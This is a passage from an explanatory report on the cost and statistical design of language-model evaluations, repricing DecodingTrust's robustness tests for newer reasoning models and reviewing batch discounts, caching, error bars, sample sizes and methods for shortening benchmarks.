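According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, reasoning tokens are billed as output, and a model may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. Deciding whether a film review is favourable should be near the low end, because models adjust their effort to the task's difficulty. In the multilingual mathematics test by Hämmerl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used fewer than 400 tokens per problem on average. At 400 tokens per prompt, the OOD test would cost $864 on GPT-6.2 Astra. The actual bill could well be lower for such simple questions, but finding out would require a trial run.

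Testers can reduce this model's reasoning but can't turn it off, because the model rejects requests that set the effort to "none". GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest current model, accepts that setting. OpenAI lists it at $0.05 and $0.25 per million tokens under Flex, a discounted service it is winding down. At those prices, the full OOD test with ten-token answers would cost 81 cents.

Wang and colleagues' 2023 settings capped classification answers at 20 tokens. If a tester reused that cap on a reasoning model, the model could spend all 20 tokens on reasoning before it wrote "positive" or "negative", and the tester would pay for an empty reply. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. That many output tokens cost $1 on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the bill would be $47,190 if every reply used the full allowance. This is extremely unlikely for film reviews, but a tester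 with a fixed budget should try a few hundred prompts before sending the rest.

Reasoning also changes which parts of the test are expensive:

| Part of the test | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 10 tokens per reply | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews in different styles | $25.69 | $9.15 | $389.00 |
| News questions | $4.74 | $1.53 | $45.81 |
| Reviews with demonstrations | $200.72 | $59.17 | $991.52 |
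| News questions with demonstrations | $213.49 | $60.01 | $567.88 |

With 1,000-token replies, the cost depends far more on the number of prompts than on their length, so the reviews with demonstrations become the most expensive part, ahead of the news questions with demonstrations. The demonstrations accounted for two thirds of the cost on GPT-4 but would account for only about $79 of the $1,994, or 4 percent. Shortening the prompts would therefore save very little, while adding another version of the 872 reviews without demonstrations, which would have cost about $2 on GPT-4, would cost about $35 on GPT-6.2 Astra at this reply length.

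Longer replies have an even larger effect on the cost of testing misleading demonstrations, the most expensive subject in *DecodingTrust*. Testing GPT-4 on this subject cost $4,352. GPT-6.2 Astra could process the same tokens for about $1,167, but the cost would reach $10,480 if it gave 1,000-token replies to all 233,100 prompts.

### Half price for waiting

Most tests don't need immediate answers, and providers charge less for work that can wait. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes a service that processes a file of requests within 24 hours at half the ordinary price. The guide's first example of a suitable use is running evaluations. A batch can hold up to 50,000 requests, so all 47,079 prompts would fit into one, although the tester's limit on queued tokens might require splitting them.

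The discount applies to both input and output. It would reduce the GPT-6.2 Astra bill to about $65 with ten-token replies and $997 with 1,000-token replies. Replies would have to exceed 413 tokens, rather than 177, for the test to cost more than it did on GPT-4. OpenAI cancels any requests not completed within 24 hours and charges only for the completed ones, so the tester has to resend the missing prompts but doesn't pay for them twice.

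A tester who needs results sooner can use what OpenAI calls background requests. OpenAI discounts these by 40 percent if it has eight hours to finish them and by 30 percent if it has two.

### Why prompt caching saves little here

Prompt caching lets a provider save its processing of the start of a prompt and reuse it for other prompts that begin identically. This seems well suited to a test that sends the same eight demonstrations with 872 different reviews. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save the text and 0.05 times the normal price for each reuse.

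However, the shared text must be at least 1,024 tokens long. With demonstrations included, prompts in *DecodingTrust* averaged 264 tokens for reviews and 535 for news questions. Some prompts, particularly those with moral scenarios, must have been longer, but the typical prompt is much too short to qualify.

A tester could lengthen the shared text on purpose. OpenAI gives a formula for when this pays. If M is the minimum length, r the price of reuse and w the price of saving (both relative to normal input), and N the number of requests, it is cheaper to expand any shared text longer than:

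M × (r + (w − r) ÷ N)

With M = 1,024, r = 0.05, w = 1.25 and N = 872, this comes to about 53 tokens. The eight demonstrations total about 195 tokens, so padding them to 1,024 would reduce the bill. Padding the news demonstrations, which total about 414 tokens, would bring the combined saving to roughly $64. That is about half of the $130 bill for short replies but only 3 percent of the $1,994 bill for long ones, because caching doesn't reduce the cost of output.

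Padding each prompt to 1,024 tokens would also change the test. It would take about 34 more labelled reviews per prompt, and a model given 42 examples may handle Shakespearean English better than one given eight. The results would no longer be comparable with those from 2023.

The saving also depends on marking where the shared text ends. By default, OpenAI saves everything up to the end of the latest message. If the demonstrations and the review were in one message, each saved text would include a different review, so no later prompt could reuse it, and the tester would pay the 25 percent surcharge on every prompt for no benefit. Caching is much more useful for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps and resend a long history at each step.

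### What general evaluations have cost

The repriced OOD figures are calculations. Several organisations have published what they spent on other kinds of evaluation, mostly tests of general ability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on the website of a company that hosts open models, collects many of these figures:

| Evaluation | What the amount covers | Cost |
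|---|---|---|
| HELM, 2022 | One commercial model on 42 kinds of task | $85 to $10,926 |
| GAIA | One agent answering questions that need tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000 |

Testing 30 models on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a broad test from Stanford, cost roughly $100,000, including computing time for the open models. The cheapest commercial model to test was a small OpenAI model for writing code, and the most expensive was J1-Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model from the Israeli company AI21. The open models took between 540 and 4,200 hours each on a graphics processor. Broad testing was therefore already expensive before reasoning models existed, and testing some models on HELM in 2022 cost more than the estimate for testing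 GPT-4 on all eight subjects of *DecodingTrust*.

Reasoning models made even question-and-answer tests expensive. In 2025, Artificial Analysis spent about $109 running seven benchmarks on GPT-4o. Running them on o1, from OpenAI's first line of reasoning models, cost $2,767, about 25 times as much.

Agents raise the cost again because each attempt can involve many calls to the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under common conditions, spent its $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or about $1.84 each. That is nearly 200 times the cost of one prompt in the OOD test on GPT-4. The leaderboard's costs also depended heavily on the software around the model. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of agent and model reached 40 percent accuracy for $1,577, while another reached 42 percent for $171. Testing an agent on unfamiliar websites or tools is likely to cost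 closer to these amounts than to the cost of labelling film reviews.

Artificial Analysis reports the cost per task of its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. In September 2026, it found that GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task at its highest effort setting and $0.82 at its lowest. At the highest setting, the model produced 27,000 output tokens per task, which cost $1.35 at $50 per million tokens. Most of the rest was presumably the cost of input, since many of these tasks involve long documents or require the model to reread its earlier steps. For such tasks, unlike the film reviews, caching could save a good deal of money.

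By November, the cost per task had risen to $6.24 for the same model at the same token prices, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The cost rose because Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed the index in late October, adding a test of real coding work and 70 scientific research tasks and removing three older benchmarks. The two costs aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of tasks, but they show how much the choice of tasks affects the cost of testing.

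The effort setting also affects the cost. On the new index, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at low effort with 10.3 million output tokens, 55 at high effort with 25.6 million, and 57 at maximum effort with 54.3 million. Going from high to maximum effort therefore added two points and about $1,435 in output at list price. Medium effort, the default, is a reasonable choice for testing how the model behaves for ordinary users, but finding the limit of its ability would require paying for maximum effort.

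### Cheaper performance, expensive new models

The price of reaching a given score falls quickly. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 and cost $3.26 per task. On 29 September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported that a model costing $0.72 per task scored within one point of it. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of its cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

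*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what benchmarks cost to run, attributes the falling price of a fixed level of performance to competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Testing each new leading model has not become cheaper in the same way, because developers use much of the gain to build larger models that reason for longer. For instance, GPT-6 Astra cost about 60 percent more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced at the top of OpenAI's range. Astra's price per token was two and a half times as high, but it used fewer tokens.

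However, the cost does not rise with every release. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than GPT-6 Astra and costs 20 percent less per token, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it also uses fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. If its replies to the OOD test were also shorter, the cost of running the test would fall by more than 20 percent.

Two models with the same general score can respond very differently to unfamiliar inputs. A company that plans to use GPT-6 Astra therefore can't rely on an OOD test of GPT-6.2 Sol, even though Sol has a similar score and is cheaper to test.

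### What it costs to make the test items

Testers first have to create the prompt variants. Suppose a current model produced the 6,976 paraphrased review sentences in *DecodingTrust*, using 70 prompt tokens and 300 output tokens (including reasoning) for each. The whole set would cost about $22 with GPT-6.2 Sol or $88 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A person taking two minutes per sentence would need 233 hours, which would cost about $4,650 at $20 an hour.

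Readers still need to check the model's sentences. Three readers at about $580 each would cost about $1,740, many times more than the rewriting. Skipping this check saves the largest expense but leaves damaged reviews in the test.

The amount of checking a test needs is hard to predict. In the multilingual mathematics test, the machine translations into Uzbek needed more than 50 times as many revisions as those into Hindi. Items in the least familiar languages or styles are the most useful for an OOD test, but they may also be the ones a model writes worst and few people are qualified to correct.

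Testers also pay for items they later discard. In general:

cost per usable item = (cost of writing + cost of checking) ÷ share kept

Zhang and colleagues kept 1,205 of the 2,108 new grade-school word problems written for GSM1k, so each usable problem cost about 1.75 times as much as each problem written. If writing and checking a problem took 20 minutes at $20 an hour, all 2,108 would have cost about $14,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's output on the 1,205 problems would cost about $48 at 1,000 tokens per problem. Harder problems need better-paid writers. For MATH-Perturb, 12 doctoral students produced 558 variants of competition problems, which would come to more than $22,000 if each variant took an hour at $40.

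A second model can do some of the checking, but its price also varies. Grading one PaperBench attempt at reproducing a paper costs $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with o1, according to Hugging Face. Grading attempts at all 20 papers would therefore cost $1,320 or about $16,600. Judging whether a film review is still favourable is far simpler and would cost a tiny fraction of that. The judge could still make the same mistakes on strange sentences as the model under test, particularly if both come from the same company.

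Testers can reuse a test set on many models at no further cost. Publishing the items makes it easier for others to reuse them too, but the items may then end up in the training data of later models. If that happens, the testers have to pay for new ones.

### Who can still afford independent testing?

Hugging Face's article argues that cost now limits who can test leading AI systems independently, because academic groups, government AI safety institutes and journalists run out of money before they reach their technical limits. Testing six agents on PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200 per evaluation, because many groups could not afford the full benchmark.

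These prices are good evidence that small groups can't run the largest agent tests, but weaker evidence of how many groups have given up, since the article doesn't include a count. They also aren't much evidence of what tests made of short questions cost. With the batch discount and 1,000-token replies, the 2023 OOD test would cost about $997 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $249 on GPT-6.2 Sol. A funded university group could easily pay either amount, and a student or a small newspaper could probably afford the $249.

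The pace of releases is a greater problem for such groups than the price of one run. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Running the OOD test once on each, with 1,000-token replies and no discount, would have cost about $5,980. GPT-6 Sol was the newest model in its line for seven days, so a group that needed two weeks to analyse its results would have published them after OpenAI had replaced the model.

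Some of the spending is avoidable because several organisations pay to run the same tests on the same models. Hugging Face recommends publishing the result for every item in a common format, and describes one called Every Eval Ever, which the EvalEval Coalition maintains. This would be especially useful for OOD tests, whose conclusions depend on how the tester scores refusals. With the original replies, another researcher could recalculate meaningful accuracy or a net score, or remove the damaged reviews, without paying to generate new replies.

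Specialist firms also publish test results that anyone can read for free. Artificial Analysis now includes a test called AA-Symmetry in one of its indexes. It checks whether a model keeps to its decision when the options are moved or reworded, and whether it adapts correctly when the question is negated. These changes are milder than Shakespearean English or a new rule of arithmetic. A buyer worried about a particular kind of unfamiliar input, such as complaints written in a regional dialect, will still have to collect examples and pay for the test.

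## How much testing is enough, and can it be done for less?

The number of items a test needs depends mainly on the smallest drop in accuracy it has to detect. About 100 film reviews would probably have been enough to detect GPT-4's 11-percentage-point drop on the stronger Bible-style version in *DecodingTrust*. Even the full set of 872 reviews may have been too small to detect GPT-4's 1.7-point drop on Shakespearean words. Testers can often run far fewer items than a benchmark contains, but most methods for choosing them rely on older models' results and become less accurate when a new model is stronger than those models.

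### Chance in an accuracy score

A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, and a different selection would have given a slightly different score. The typical size of that variation is the standard error, √(a × (1 − a) ÷ n) for accuracy a on n independent questions. In a large test, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the model's accuracy on all such questions about 95 percent of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score, as researchers in other sciences commonly do.

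GPT-4 labelled 94.38 percent of the original reviews correctly (standard error 0.78 points) and 92.66 percent of those with Shakespearean words (standard error 0.88 points). If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.78² + 0.88²) = 1.18 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of up to 2.3 points. The 1.7-point drop is within that range, but the drop on the Bible-style version is far outside it.

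Scores based on part of a test are less certain than they look. GPT-4's meaningful accuracy on the 2023 news questions was 73.6 percent, but this is based on only the 72 questions it answered out of 263. With "I don't know" as an extra option, it answered only 29 questions and scored 86.2 percent. The 1.96 rule is unreliable for such small samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in a 2025 position paper against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval is better for small samples and gives ranges of about 62 to 82 percent and 69 to 95 percent. These overlap so much that the 13-point gain could be chance. The rise in refusals, from 191 to 234 questions, is much better supported because it is based on all 263 questions.

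### Comparing the same items in pairs

The calculation for Shakespearean words ignored the fact that both scores come from the same reviews. A review that is hard to judge in plain English will usually be hard in the altered version too, so it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. A paired comparison uses only the items whose result changed. If b items were right before the change and wrong after it, and c items were wrong before and right after:

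fall in accuracy = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

GPT-4 got 15 fewer reviews right with Shakespearean words, but the two accuracies don't show how many results changed in each direction. If 20 reviews went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the margin for chance would be 1.1 points, and the fall of 1.7 points would be clear evidence of an effect. If the numbers were 45 and 30, the margin would be 1.9 points and the fall could be chance. The fall is clear evidence only if fewer than about 58 results changed. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, about 106 would have changed, so the paired comparison could well turn an inconclusive result into a clear one at no extra cost.

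The same method works for comparing two models that answer the same questions. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing gives a gain in precision that Miller calls "free". In one example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, Miller says pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12. Miller uses 1/9 to calculate that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, and advises writing at least 1,000. With 1/12, the test needs about 727.

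### How many items to test

A tester can run the calculation in reverse and find the number of items before paying for them. Let d be the smallest fall worth detecting and v the share of items whose result changes in either direction. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

items needed ≈ 7.85 × (v − d²) ÷ d²

| Fall to detect | If 10% of results change | If 20% of results change |
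|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |

Detecting a fall in accuracy half as large takes about four times as many items. GPT-4 made 98 more errors on the stronger Bible-style version of the 872 reviews, so at least 98 of its results changed. If 15 percent changed in all, 85 reviews would have been enough to detect the fall. For Shakespearean words, with 5 percent of results changing, it would have taken about 1,300 reviews.

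Cutting 872 reviews to 85 would have saved only about $2 per altered copy on GPT-4, but much more on human checking. Three readers spending 15 seconds on each review could judge all 85 in about an hour of combined work. A small set of checked variants would probably have been more useful than a large set of doubtful ones.

### Items that resemble one another

These formulas assume that items are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores to account for such groups. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, it nearly doubled.

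OOD tests are especially prone to this problem because they reuse source items. The ten altered copies of the film reviews contain 8,720 sentences, but these are versions of only 872 originals. GPT-4's average accuracy on them was 87.9 percent, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.35 points. If GPT-4 had got each original right in all ten versions or wrong in all ten, the true standard error would be 1.1 points. The real figure is somewhere between the two. Likewise, three trials with the same 855 news questions provide less information than 2,565 separate questions would.

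Items can also be related without sharing a source. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for such links in four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. They shuffled each model's results among the items, which kept its total score but broke any link between items. Models succeeded and failed on the same items more often in the real results than in the shuffled ones. When the team reweighted the items, for example by giving less weight to those that resembled others, scores changed by up to 10 percent and models moved up to five places in the ranking.

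Those are the largest changes, and some of the weightings were arbitrary, but equal weighting is also a choice. The average over the ten altered copies counts tweets and Bible verses equally, although a company that reads customer messages will receive many more tweets. The company should weight the styles by how often it expects them, or report each one separately.

### What repeated trials add

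A few-shot score depends on which demonstrations are in the prompt, and adding test items doesn't measure that effect. Wang and colleagues ran three trials of their demonstration tests. Running only one would have lowered the GPT-4 bill from $444.64 to about $168.50, but they couldn't have estimated how much the score varies between sets of demonstrations. Without that estimate, they couldn't have told whether a one-point gain came from matching demonstrations or from a lucky choice of examples.

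Three trials still give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the true spread could be from half to six times the measured spread. A tester who can afford only one trial could use a different set of demonstrations for each third of the reviews. The average would then depend less on any one set, although differences between the thirds would partly reflect which reviews they contained.

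Asking the same question again deals with another kind of variation, the randomness in a model's own answers. If a model answers each of n questions K times:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance within a question averages 1/6. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, answering four times reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions costs the same as answering each one twice and reduces the variance by half, so adding questions is better if somebody has already written them.

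Setting the temperature to zero, as Wang and colleagues did for classification, makes a model's answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so merely to reduce variance. In his true/false example, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it would usually give at the normal temperature. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, so the tester gains no precision. If the model gives its answer in the first token and the provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can instead record the probability of the correct answer. This removes the randomness without changing the model's behaviour, but it does not work for models that reason before answering.

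Repeating tests matters more for agents, which can fail at any of many steps. Hugging Face estimates that running every test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Under Miller's assumptions, eight runs would reduce the standard error of the average by only 35 percent. The stronger reason to pay for eight runs is to find out whether an agent succeeds every time. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when an agent must succeed in all eight.

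*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar gap for agents that do construction companies' accounts. The best of three open models succeeded in 67 percent of its attempts at 40 tasks but completed only 38 percent of the tasks in all five attempts, even at temperature zero. If every task had the same 67 percent chance of success, the agent would have completed only 14 percent of them in all five attempts, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. With 40 tasks, the 38 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but the 29-point drop from 67 percent is too large to dismiss.

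### Testing in stages

One way to cut the cost of testing is to give every model a small test and only the top candidates a detailed one. In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues studied this approach for the HELM benchmark, using a procedure called Flash-HELM. According to Hugging Face, they got nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

*DecodingTrust* divides naturally into two such stages. On GPT-4, the style and news tests without demonstrations cost $30.43, and the tests with demonstrations cost $414.21. At those prices, running both stages on ten models would cost about $4,450, while running the first on all ten and the second on only the best two would cost about $1,130. However, the first stage could eliminate a model that would have done well in the second. Matching demonstrations helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4, so a weak score without demonstrations does not rule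 out a good one with them.

### Representative items

Other methods select a small set of items to represent the whole benchmark. Anchor Points (2023) groups items that past models tended to get right or wrong together, then tests one item from each group. Suppose three groups contain 50, 30 and 20 percent of the items, and a new model answers the first two representatives correctly and the third incorrectly. Its estimated accuracy is 50 + 30 = 80 percent. Hugging Face reports that between 1 and 30 examples were enough to rank 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, an older language test.

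tinyBenchmarks (2024) uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. In a common version of the theory:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Past results give d and s for every item. A new model's answers to a few items give an estimate of θ, which predicts its results on the rest. Hugging Face reports that this reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent. For a model with 70 percent accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.7 points, so the method roughly halves the error.

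### When the new model is stronger

All these estimates assume that the new model finds the same items hard as the old ones did. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested that assumption with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one experiment, they divided the models at random into old and new. In the other, the weakest half served as the old models and the strongest 30 percent as the new ones, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. Each new model answered 50 items. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

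| Method | New models similar to old | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted by group | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learned from old models to predict the full score from results on the 50 items. It was among the best methods for similar models and among the worst for stronger ones, probably because their scores were higher than any it had learned from. The tinyBenchmarks method did not fail in the same way, but it lost all its advantage over a random sample.

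Only the corrected prediction beat random sampling on average in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the old models' results, then uses the tested items to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. With N items in the benchmark and n tested:

estimate = A + ((N − n) ÷ N) × (U − T)

A is the model's accuracy on the tested items, T is its predicted accuracy on those items, and U is its predicted accuracy on the untested ones. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of 50 sampled reviews right, and the predictions are 85 percent for the sample and 82 percent for the other 822. The sample was evidently slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate drops to about 77 percent. Predictions that are uniformly too high do little harm, because the error appears in both U and T and cancels.

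Zhang and colleagues found that, for stronger models, 100 random items beat every method with 50, so a tester who can run twice as many items may be better off with a larger random sample than with another method. They also write that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method even for similar models, but their averages do not support this at the smallest size, where 100 random items had an error of 3.3 points and the regression with 50 items had 2.9.

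Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, reached similar conclusions with newer models and over 70 benchmarks. They varied the strength, developer and release date of the models, and methods that learned from past records did worse than random sampling every time. They call these "OOD" tests, but the models were new, not the kinds of input.

They also explain why a random sample occasionally gives very inaccurate scores. Models tend to fail on the same items, so an easy sample raises every model's score together, and testing more models does not average this out. Their method, BestRand, draws a large pool of items and has five inexpensive models answer them. It then draws 128 smaller samples from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. On 44 text benchmarks, this lowered the average error from 3.47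 to 2.92 points.

A random sample would need about 40 percent more items to match BestRand's improvement. To choose 100 items, BestRand needs 2,000 answers from the five models, while 40 more random items need only 40 answers from each model under test. If all the models cost the same to run, BestRand saves money only after about 50 models have been tested. It makes more sense when the five models are very cheap to run or their answers are already published.

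### Choosing items during the test

An adaptive test selects each item based on the results of earlier ones, as some computerised examinations do. It can drop a subject once the model's answers become predictable and use the remaining budget where performance is still uncertain. The plain average is then misleading, because the test may have included too many hard items. One remedy is to give less weight to the kinds of items that the test was more likely to select.

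*ProEval* (2026) tested this approach with budgets as small as 1 percent of a benchmark. In its hardest setting, the program had no past results for the benchmark and had to predict difficulty from how similar its questions were in meaning to those of other benchmarks. It beat random sampling on six of nine datasets and did worse on the other three. It also had trouble with models that behaved very differently from earlier ones.

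Similarity in meaning is probably a poor predictor of results on an OOD test. A film review and its Shakespearean version mean the same thing, so a program that relies on meaning would predict nearly the same result on both and miss the effect of the style. Adaptive tests also have to wait for answers before sending more questions, which makes it hard to use the half-price batch service.

### Shorter tests for agents

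Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because many contain only 50 to 300 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents completed. Tasks that all agents complete, or that none do, don't help rank them. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The information is highest when p is 50 percent and falls to half its maximum at about 15 and 85 percent.

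| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Median saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | 95 | $188.70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (programming) | 50 | 21 | $94.50 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | $70.30 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 15 | $44.10 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | $39.30 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | $9.80 |

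The savings add up to about $447 out of total median costs of about $720 for full runs, assuming that the remaining tasks cost as much as the average one. The short version's rankings closely matched those from the full benchmarks, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, even for agents with unfamiliar software or later release dates. Predictions of scores were much less accurate, so Ndzomga advises publishing only rankings, not scores, from the short version.

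Ndzomga found random samples too erratic, with rank correlations as low as 0.54, but Zhang and colleagues found them hard to beat. The two studies measure different things. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of a score, but with only 15 or 20 tasks it can easily rank two similar agents in the wrong order.

The filter also needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and about fifteen before the choice of tasks becomes stable. It failed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, where only four of 65 tasks had medium difficulty. If agents suddenly improve, the chosen tasks can become too easy, and a new full run is then needed. The study's check on later agents covered only three and a half months.

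Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, don't use past results. Their best method for estimating scores sorts tasks by features such as type, source and length, then takes one from each category in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running the 100 programming tasks it chose instead of all 500 lowered the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a score 0.8 points from the full one. A random sample of 100 would come that close about one time in six, so this example alone is weak evidence. The method also had the lowest median error on five of ten benchmarks, which is more convincing.

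Testers who want to find failures can have a language model rate the difficulty of tasks in advance, then run the hardest. In one test, 53 percent of the tasks chosen this way ended in failure, compared with 27 percent of a random sample from the same set. This nearly doubles the number of failures found for the same money, but the resulting failure rate does not show how often failures occur in ordinary use.

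### Choosing items for a new kind of shift

None of these studies tested whether items chosen using ordinary inputs still represent the benchmark after a shift such as a change of style. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because GPT-4 misjudged at least 98 reviews in the stronger Bible-style version that it had judged correctly in plain English. A filter that removed reviews for being too easy in plain English would have removed many of these reviews.

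The safest way to shorten an OOD test is probably to draw source items at random, or evenly from categories such as length and subject, and to use the same items in every version. An easy sample raises scores on both the originals and the variants, so it distorts the difference between them much less than it distorts the scores themselves. Once several models have been tested on the full OOD set, their results on the variants could guide a better selection of items for that shift.

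### Sharing results item by item

Paired comparisons and most of these selection methods need each model's result on every item, but developers usually publish only the average. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for both averages and item-level results. The main record states who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how they scored it. An optional second file holds the prompts, replies and scores for individual items. In May 2026, the project's collection contained more than 200,000 overall results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The team estimates that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents or repeated runs.

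The settings matter because two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference comes from the testing software. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of the results in their collection do not identify the service or program that ran the model. On average across the 31 formats they collected, only 23 percent of results state the temperature. The collection can preserve these details only if someone recorded them.

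Comparing a new run with old records can also be misleading. The team repeated 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores agreed, and random variation in the answers could explain the rest. On another test, the two runs used different examples from the same dataset, so the results could not be compared. A tester who compares a new run on altered items with an old run on the originals could therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the shift. Running both versions afresh is safer when the expected fall in scores is small.

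Shared records are more useful for choosing items and planning the size of a test. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to predict scores from stored replies even when the earlier models did not all answer the same questions. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators to publish one simple file with a row for every agent and task, since they already have the data. Testers who worry that published items will enter training data could withhold the text and release only item numbers and scores, which would still be enough for a paired comparison.
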